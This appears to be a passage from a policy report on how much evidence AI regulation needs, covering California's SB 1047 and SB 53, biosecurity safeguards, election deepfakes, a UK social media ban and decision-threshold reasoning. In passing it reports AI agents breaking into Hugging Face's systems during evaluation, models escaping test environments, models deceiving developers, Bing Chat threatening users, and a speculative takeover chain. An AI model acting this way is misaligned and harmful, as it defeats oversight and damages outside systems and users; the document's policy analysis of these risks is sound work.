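Companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job losses aren't on that list, though signatories must also consider whether other risks qualify for assessment. Their tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must also gather evidence from other sources, such as published research, incident data, forecasts and interviews with experts.

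In the Code, external validity concerns whether a test predicts how the model behaves outside the test. A company could meet that standard for manipulation by showing that its chatbot argues as persuasively with ordinary users as with paid volunteers, without estimating how many voters the chatbot reaches or whether it changes their votes. For loss of control, a company would struggle to meet the standard if it relied on published research like the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues graded, none of which achieved high external validity.

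## Where mismatched standards distorted risk assessment and law

Regulators have written a lot about how to test an AI system, but lawmakers have no similar guide to how much evidence a law needs. They often borrow a standard that suits a different claim. Asking for past victims is the wrong test of whether a future model could help kill thousands of people, because the claim could be true before anyone has died. Similarly, a test of how well AI writes doesn't show whether it changes elections. A matched standard requires evidence about the claim that the decision depends on. Four cases show what happened when the standard didn't match, and how much a better match would have changed.

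### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. Its supporters claimed that these models could soon contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers would have had to write safety plans before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, and outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

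Supporters of California's SB 1047 could point to models' capabilities and to warnings from scientists, but not to a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but said that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

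The claim needed evidence that models were getting closer to dangerous abilities, that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and that the bill's safeguards would reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. Newsom's message called for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. This request for evidence about abilities fit the claim better than the letter's demand for evidence of harm.

Newsom asked three academics to lead an expert review, which came out in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that evidence for policy includes historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as observed harm. They note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than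 it is, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do and nobody has an equally good theory of AI models. Their case is stronger when they list what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and a Google model had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. This was the kind of trajectory Newsom had asked for, although it came from the companies' own tests.

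In July 2025 Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to draw on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). Newsom signed it that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. SB 53 has no mandatory audits, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing dangerous models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a marginal risk test, because it excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form without a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the ones behind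 chatbots).

SB 53's definition of an incident brought back the demand for observed harm. Three of its four types of critical safety incident require that somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. When AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the state said that the episode didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A duty to report near misses, like the one pilots have, could have covered it.

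Newsom has since moved back towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November his office published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links these recommendations to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

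A matched standard would probably not have saved SB 1047 as written. Officials in 2024 had no reliable way to judge which models posed an "unreasonable" risk, so the ban on releasing them was hard to justify. The duties to test and report were easier to justify because they would have produced the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but makes process rules more urgent. A governor of California can't sign only the parts of such a bill he likes, so the most likely effect of a matched standard is that something like SB 53 would have become law a year earlier.

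### Safeguards against biological misuse

Opponents of SB 1047 treated a lack of proof as a reason not to act, but a few months later AI companies treated a similar lack of proof as a reason for caution.

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In February 2025 the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need them. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary. They included filters that block answers about such weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

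The companies had results from knowledge tests and a few small trials. Testing the claim required a trial in which novices did laboratory work, with enough participants to measure the effect and a threshold, set in advance, for how much help would be worrying. The results of the closest match, the Active Site trial, were published nine months after Anthropic's decision. It found no clear benefit from AI but was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. Anyone who counts a doubling as significant help would therefore have kept the safeguards, so a matched standard would probably have given the companies a better reason for the same decision.

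The choice of default also affects what evidence companies produce. A company that has to keep its safeguards until tests rule out a danger has a reason to run large trials, because small ones never rule out much. If regulators can't act until somebody proves the danger, the company benefits from trials too small to detect anything. The cautious default imposed a fairly small burden here, since the filters mainly inconvenienced some people with legitimate questions about biology. The burden would be larger under a law covering models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, so a developer might have to withhold the model altogether.

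### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which almost 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The forum's report linked the risk to AI and to the many upcoming elections. The forecasters could cite AI's ability to imitate real people, and soon they had an example. Two days before the New Hampshire primary that month, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

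Testing the claim that AI would disrupt elections required evidence of how many voters saw AI-generated material, whether it changed what they did, and whether it had more effect than edited videos and false captions made without AI. Researchers have mostly been able to count only what circulated. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral AI fakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

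Sceptics of these counts reply that fact-checkers can't recognize everything AI has made. If fact-checkers rated 1,000 false posts and recognized ten as AI-made, but missed nine out of every ten AI posts, the real number would be 100, or 10% of the total. For AI to have made half of the posts, they would have had to miss 49 out of every 50 AI posts. The true share could therefore be several times the published one, but it is unlikely to be close to half.

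The reply is more persuasive about effects that don't involve false posts, such as those of private conversations with chatbots. People may also start to doubt genuine photographs and recordings. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. Such gradual changes would show up in repeated surveys of what voters believe and trust, and sceptics could say in advance how large a change they expect. The counts are also from 2024, and campaigns' use of AI has changed since.

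Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. He described threats to democracy and the spread of misinformation as "current, rapidly evolving risks", although nobody had shown that deepfakes had changed an election. A federal judge blocked most of one of the laws in October 2024 because it restricted too much protected speech. The US Federal Communications Commission took a narrower step in February 2024, ruling that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls also cover AI-generated voices.

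The federal ruling needed only evidence that callers were deceiving people, which the New Hampshire calls provided. A broad ban on deceptive political content, if its purpose is to protect election results, needs evidence that such content affects them. If each measure had been held to the evidence its purpose required, the federal ruling would have been the same, but California might have limited its law to false information about when, where and whether people can vote.

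### Bans for under-16s

Supporters of a social media ban for children claim that it would make children safer and healthier. In the UK, they offered several kinds of evidence of harm. Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026) cites research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. One in five 16- to 18-year-olds said social media had at some point made them feel that life wasn't worth living, and about a third had received sexual messages or violent images from strangers. Doctors also described what they saw in their patients.

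This evidence is about life with social media, but the claim is about the effects of a government ban, so testing it required comparing children under a ban with similar children without one. Amy Orben told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that there wasn't yet much evidence on how effective a ban might be. Australia had banned under-16s from social media only in December 2025, and researchers there were still following thousands of families. Australia's experience so far shows that a government can introduce a ban, but it doesn't yet show that children benefit.

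Enforcement matters especially because a ban's effect on a child depends on what her friends do. According to Ofcom, 82% of children aged 10 to 12 use social media, although most large platforms set a minimum age of 13. If many children evade a new limit as easily, those who obey it could end up like the invented student Alice, who was worse off when she alone quit and better off when her whole school did. A weakly enforced ban could therefore be worse than either a strict ban or no ban.

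The House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 for a ban, but the House of Commons rejected it. They agreed on a compromise that requires ministers to introduce age restrictions or restrictions on platform features after a consultation. Ministers then chose a ban for under-16s. The Science Media Centre collected scientists' comments on press reports of the decision in *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s* (2026).

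Holly Bear, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, called a ban a blunt tool that went further than the evidence could support. She said that vulnerable children also find help online and that a ban leaves harmful content in place for everyone who turns 16. Dennis Ougrin of Queen Mary University of London described himself as largely agnostic and said he would support a ban if high-quality evidence showed a substantial fall in self-harm, depression, exploitation and cyberbullying. Rafe Clayton of the University of Leeds said that the global evidence supports restrictions and that the government was right to respond to public concern.

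James Davenport, a fellow of the computing institute BCS, made the most useful comparison for defenders of a ban on social media for children. Most people have drunk alcohol before they turn 18, yet few want to repeal the age limit for that reason. The comparison answers the objection that children will get round a ban, but not Bear's argument, because doctors know much more about what alcohol does to children than about what social media does.

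Under a matched standard, ministers could still have chosen a ban, since the evidence against one is as limited as the evidence for it, but they would have introduced it differently. They could have started in some regions before others, or restricted features such as endless scrolling first, and compared the results. Bear recommends building the evaluation into the policy from the start.

Legislators have begun to propose age limits for chatbots as well. In October 2025 US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. California's milder 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators, among other things, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. The evidence on chatbots and teenagers is thinner than the evidence on social media, and much of it consists of case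 reports.

Researchers could improve the evidence on companion chatbots more easily than the evidence on social media. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses a place where her friends meet, whereas conversations with a chatbot are mostly private. A trial that took companion chatbots away from randomly chosen teenagers would therefore come closer to showing what a ban would do than the equivalent trial of social media. It would still miss any harm that continues after a teenager stops using them.

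### Four recurring errors

People often treat what AI can do as evidence of its effects on society, as the election forecasters did when they inferred how AI would affect voters from what it could fake. This tends to cause false alarms, because each step between a system and society can weaken the effect. The inference is less of a mistake when people are deciding on precautions. Anthropic claimed only that its model might help someone build a weapon, and a capability is reasonable evidence for that.

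The opposite mistake is to treat a null result among individuals as proof that a whole society is safe. Opposing the UK ban because adults felt only slightly better after a few weeks off Facebook would be an example, since a national ban changes what every child's friends do. Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority, such as teenagers who receive sexual messages from strangers.

Some people demand observed harm for events that have never happened. Casper and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If each flight had the same risk of disaster p, the chance of nine safe flights would be (1 − p)⁹, and this stays above 5% until p reaches

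1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%.

An engineer who looked only at the flight record couldn't have ruled out a risk of one in four. But the engineers had other evidence, such as damage to seals on earlier flights. The equivalent for AI is a record of near misses and test results.

Focusing on harms that are easy to count can also lead governments to neglect harms that are spread thinly. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A hiring system that wrongly rejected 1% of five million applicants would harm 50,000 people without meeting this definition, because no single incident would be large enough. A law on catastrophes needs some such limit, but a government that worked mainly on catastrophes would overlook those applicants. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that ministers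 had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, while the law left gaps in protection against discrimination.

Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people openly, but that such models still associate the group with subtler stereotypes. A regulator who tested only for open insults would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

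### Lobbying, competition and politics

California's decisions give some reason to think that politicians may talk about evidence without being moved by it. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on dozens of policies including SB 1047. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist, and suggests that Newsom was considering a run for president. None of this shows what Newsom would have done without the lobbying.

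AI companies were also divided over SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by a supporter of the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after changes to the text.

Newsom's later choices are harder to explain by evidence alone. He had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by their size, but SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies had fought most of the provisions that SB 53 left out. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a similar emphasis on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators would favour such laws if they were concerned that the evidence was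 thin, but also if they wanted laws that companies would accept.

Bommasani and colleagues summarize which AI risks already had clear evidence of harm, according to the International Scientific Report, and which had unclear but growing evidence. If the strength of the evidence had decided the outcomes of several California bills, those on the well-established harms should have done best.

| Risk | Evidence | California bills | Outcome |
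|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Clear | Several in 2024 | Signed |
| Biased automated decisions | Clear | A discrimination bill in 2024 | Failed |
| Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Unclear but growing | SB 1047 in 2024, SB 53 in 2025 | Vetoed, then signed |
| Election deepfakes | In neither group | Three in 2024 | Signed, one then mostly blocked in court |

The discrimination bill had better evidence behind it than SB 53 but still failed. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that large technology companies lobbied against it, and that nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including a health insurer and a dating app. Few businesses would fight a law against sexual deepfakes. The discrimination bill would also have cost far more companies money, so a legislator might have rejected it on its merits. Still, the comparison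 suggests that opposition mattered more than evidence in deciding which bills survived.

Evidence norms seem to have had more effect on the content of the laws. Wiener took SB 53's central idea from the expert report, which answered a question about evidence that Newsom had raised. Lobbyists can also use calls for evidence to delay regulation, as Casper and colleagues describe the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries doing. They also object that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, went on to co-lead California's expert report. Yet that report widened the definition of evidence and recommended more disclosure by companies, which would be surprising if industry influence were the whole explanation.

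The biology safeguards best fit the explanation that companies acted on evidence. Competition gives a company a reason to release models quickly and with fewer restrictions, but Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some disadvantage by adding safeguards that no law required. Anthropic had written down in advance what finding would trigger its safeguards, so its decision followed a rule about evidence. However, the companies wrote the rules and judged their own tests, and a reputation for safety has commercial value.

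Politics explains the UK ban better. Ministers chose it before results from the Australian studies were available and before a planned evaluation funded by the Wellcome charity could begin to measure its effects, so new evidence that a ban works can't have been the reason. Clayton defended the decision partly because the government was acting on public concern, which is a legitimate reason in a democracy but not evidence that a ban will help.

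All four cases are well known because people argued about them, so we can't tell from them how often mismatched standards change a decision. Researchers could find out by collecting every AI bill introduced in several state legislatures over several years. Without knowing each bill's outcome, they would rate the evidence behind it, its cost to companies and the lobbying against it, then check which of the three best predicted whether it became law. American state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, so there would be enough cases to separate the explanations, at least roughly.

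## How strong the evidence should be before acting

Waiting for strong evidence can let a harm spread, while acting early can needlessly restrict something useful. Both international expert bodies on AI call this the evidence dilemma. How much proof a decision needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be, so no single standard of proof resolves the dilemma.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

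*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), a paper in the philosophy of science, makes the classic argument that how strong evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should want to be surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

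The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) showed that scientists take such risks well before they reach a conclusion. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours, and other pathologists re-examined them twice over the next 12 years, with different counts each time. In the last evaluation, which the paper industry had requested, seven experts disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its limits on dioxins.

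How a pathologist classifies borderline growths can affect regulation. Calling them all harmless will miss some cancers and may leave the public with too little protection, while calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms and may make companies pay for unnecessary rules. Regulators who see only the final count can't tell how the pathologist classified the borderline cases. AI researchers make similar choices. When Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on AI models' situational awareness, stricter scoring changed the rating from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible".

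### A rule for when to act

Rudner's argument doesn't give a number, but doctors have a simple way to calculate one. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. If an official acts and the danger isn't real, society pays C, the cost of needless action. If she doesn't act and the danger is real, society loses M, the cost of missed harm. M is the damage that action would have prevented, minus what the action would have cost. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when

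p × M > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + M).

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) introduced this kind of calculation for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. This is the same formula, with H in place of C and B in place of M.

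Suppose, using invented figures, that a type of AI model might help criminals do $10 billion of damage. A ban would prevent all of it but cost $4 billion in lost benefits. Requiring companies to report incidents would cost them $20 million and let the authorities prevent a tenth of the damage.

| | Reporting duty | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the danger isn't real (C) | $0.02 billion | $4 billion |
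| Damage prevented if it is real | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Net loss from not acting (M) | $0.98 billion | $6 billion |
| Act if the probability exceeds | 2% | 40% |

An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real should require reports but not ban the models. Each threshold compares a measure with doing nothing. Compared with the reporting duty, the ban costs $3.98 billion more and prevents $9 billion more damage if the danger is real, so it is the better choice only when the chance of danger is above about 44%.

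The official could also pay for more evidence first. Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one a doctor should do nothing, above the higher one she should treat at once, and in between she should order a test. Suppose a trial costing $0.2 billion would settle whether the danger is real, and the official would ban the models only if it was. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 0.2 + 4p, compared with 10p for doing nothing and 4 for banning the models now. The trial is the cheapest option when p is between about 3% and 95%.

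That range shrinks if criminals can do damage while the trial is running:

| Share of the damage done during the trial | Run the trial if the probability is between |
|---|---|
| None | 3% and 95% |
| A tenth | 4% and 76% |
| Half | 20% and 42% |

This example illustrates the evidence dilemma. Research is nearly always worth doing when harm comes slowly, but when harm comes fast, the official often has to choose between acting now and not acting at all. A real trial would also be less conclusive than the one in the example, which would further narrow the range of cases where research is worth doing.

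### Why a 5% significance test answers a different question

The p in the rule is the probability that the danger is real, whereas a p-value is calculated by assuming that it isn't. The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 that a p-value doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, according to Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

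To get from one to the other, an official needs to know how likely the danger seemed before the trial and how often the trial would detect it. The Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for biology novices, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the odds do double, such a trial therefore comes out non-significant 64% of the time. If AI has no effect, it does so 95% of the time. Suppose an official thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a doubling and a 70% chance of no effect. After a non-significant result, the probability of a doubling is

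(0.30 × 0.64) ÷ (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

The trial should barely have changed her mind. If the danger in the example is a doubling, 22% is still far above the threshold for a reporting duty and below the threshold for a ban.

A statistically significant result can also be a weak guide to action. If an effect had only a 1% chance of being real, and a trial with 80% power detected it at the 5% level, the probability that it was real would rise to about 14%. An official would then have reason to require reports, but she might impose a ban instead if she read a headline about a "statistically significant" danger.

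The usual error rates also don't reflect how much harm each error would do. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes an example by the economist Charles Manski. Patients on the existing treatment live for one year on average, while a new treatment would give them either four months or five years. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The expected loss from the first error is 0.05 × 8 months, or about 12 days of life. The expected loss from the second is 0.20 × 4 years, or nearly ten months. Swapping the two error rates would cut the larger loss to about ten weeks and raise the smaller one to about seven weeks.

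*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) states that medical researchers often report results only for groups large enough to pass the usual statistical tests. If researchers studying AI did the same, they would leave out small groups of users, such as teenagers with a history of mental illness, who may be most at risk.

Defenders of significance testing reply that the problem is the habit of using a 5% significance level for everything. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) shows that someone testing whether a device is faulty can choose the level based on how serious it would be to reject a good device or accept a bad one. This would make the test consistent with Rudner's argument, but researchers would have to state how serious each error would be, and they rarely do.

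### Objections to the rule

People who agree on every fact may still disagree about C and M. Djulbegovic and colleagues handle this by adding a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Applied to the example, the threshold becomes

weight × cost of the measure ÷ damage prevented.

Someone who cares twice as much about lost benefits as about damage from crime would ban the models only above 80%, while someone who cares half as much would do it above 20%. Their thresholds for the reporting duty would be 4% and 1%. Disagreement about values therefore matters much more for burdensome measures, and people with very different values can often support the same light one. The rule also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. A ban would impose a small loss on each of a company's customers, while the damage from crime might ruin a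 few victims.

The other input, the probability, may be meaningless for events that have never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection about the risk that AI destroys humanity. A forecaster can use past cases to estimate how often a type of patient falls ill, but there are no past cases of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. But governments also have to set priorities, and the two point out that governments don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion.

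Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) replies that the figure has no empirical basis. AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. Either guess could sound reasonable, but the resulting totals differ by a factor of about ten.

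*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends the use of such probabilities in policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting site, so she has a professional interest in the answer. The best argument for her position is that officials can't avoid making some estimate. If a ban is worthwhile when the probability is above 40%, an official who rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it.

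A range may be enough for a decision. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends that researchers report the whole range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of picking one. If the range in the example ran from 5% to 30%, the official should require reports but not impose a ban, wherever in that range the true figure lies. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk.

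Comparing the probability of harm with a threshold doesn't settle whether to act if the range of estimates includes the threshold, as it does for extinction. Suppose a worldwide pause cost $4 trillion and would prevent a loss worth $1,000 trillion. The pause would be worthwhile if the probability of that loss were above 0.4%. Hubinger's estimate is far above that, and a sceptic's might be far below. Economists have rules for choosing without any probability. One of them, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. With only two options, that amounts to assuming a 50% chance of danger, so a campaigner could justify almost any ban by describing a large enough disaster. For extinction, then, the threshold makes clear what people disagree about but doesn't settle the disagreement.

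The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin objected that scientists should not set these values. They argued that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave it to the people who use the science to weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 22% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 22%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. His reply is logically neat but not very worrying in practice, since a user who gets an estimate with its margin of error can still apply her own values.

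Douglas has the stronger reply, because the choices about how to read the liver slides in the dioxin study never reached the public, so people in Maine couldn't apply their own values to them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics were right about parts of Rudner's argument but holds that scientists who advise governments still can't avoid value judgments. The International AI Safety Report contains one wherever it uses "likely" instead of "possible". Scientists can reduce the problem by publishing the result under both strict and lenient choices, as Uuk and colleagues did, so that officials can see how much the result depends on those choices.

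### A high bar for costly measures

The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is mostly about which measures need strong evidence. In 2024 a group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that "highly committal policy" should address risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further the same year, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. He said that discussion of this risk was still largely hypothetical.

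The threshold rule supports part of this argument. Measures that would do a lot of harm if they turned out to be needless have high thresholds, and laws can be such measures because they are hard to repeal. Marginal risk also belongs in the calculation, because M should include only damage that wouldn't have happened anyway. If a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library, restricting the chatbot won't prevent the poisoning. Checking what people could do without AI can also point to a better remedy. Bommasani's group noted in *Science* in 2025 that checks by companies that sell biological materials would make weapons harder to build with or without AI.

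Marginal risk is a less reliable test when the baseline moves. Suppose 1% of novices can complete a dangerous task using only a search engine, and each new AI model raises the success rate by a tenth over the previous model. A company that compares its model with the one already on the market will always report a small increase. After ten models, the success rate will be

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%,

and nobody will have reported a large one. Regulators can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before chatbots. A fixed baseline has a drawback of its own, since restricting only the newest model prevents little if older ones remain available. Officials need the first comparison to decide whether AI is a danger and the second to decide whether a rule for one company would help.

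Casado's version also requires evidence that a government may be unable to get. Understanding marginal risk takes trials, usage data and access to models, and the companies hold most of the usage data and control most of the access. If a government can't require anything of them until it understands the risk, it may never get the evidence it needs.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues make this their main argument. They would therefore let thin evidence delay substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, but not process rules, which require developers to keep records, run tests and report results.

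Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found that the values expressed in them overwhelmingly concerned system performance, not users' rights or ethical principles.

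"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for regulation. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would document each model's intended use and basic facts, along with internal and independent risk assessments. They would also document their plans to reduce risks to society, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. In the paper's February 2025 assessment, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five, while the United States fully met one.

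McGregor explained that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from writing down what went wrong, and the documents are meant to counteract that fear. Casper and colleagues cite the 1981 case *Grimshaw v. Ford* as an example of internal records hurting a company in court. If every developer had to keep such records, keeping them would no longer put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers may find the duties burdensome, but the largest developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. The second is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should influence policy.

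The first answer is sound for registering a model, which takes some paperwork, but weaker for independent risk assessments, which can take months and expose trade secrets. A company that promises to do something voluntarily can also do it cheaply. The second answer depends on people interpreting the information correctly. A legislature could, for example, misread OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning as proof that chatbots cause suicide. Disclosure rules would work better if they required data on a comparison group as well as the count.

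### Precaution and its costs

Supporters of precaution would act before the evidence is conclusive. The moderate version of the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed for environmental policy at the 1992 Rio summit, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, because a serious harm makes M large and a cost-effective measure has a small C. The strong version requires a developer to prove that a system is safe before anyone may use it.

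The best argument for precaution comes from cases where an industry was trying to delay action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in its campaign, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Some harms also can't be undone, and a government that waits to observe one has lost its chance to prevent it.

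The strong version of the precautionary principle fails because bans can cause harm too. In Heinz and colleagues' trial, people who used the therapy chatbot Therabot had fewer symptoms of depression than those on a waiting list. A government that kept all such chatbots off the market until somebody had proved them safe would leave some people depressed whom a chatbot could have helped. Castro makes a similar point about slowing AI in general. More capable models could help researchers find security flaws and test safeguards, so a pause might remove some dangers along with some of the tools for dealing with them.

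Castro also recalls false alarms, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear with evidence, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable natural experiment for AI systems more capable than people, so the example gives sceptics limited support. Defenders and critics of precaution would both do better to estimate the harm from acting needlessly and from failing to act than to argue over who has to prove their case.

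### Minimum viable evidence

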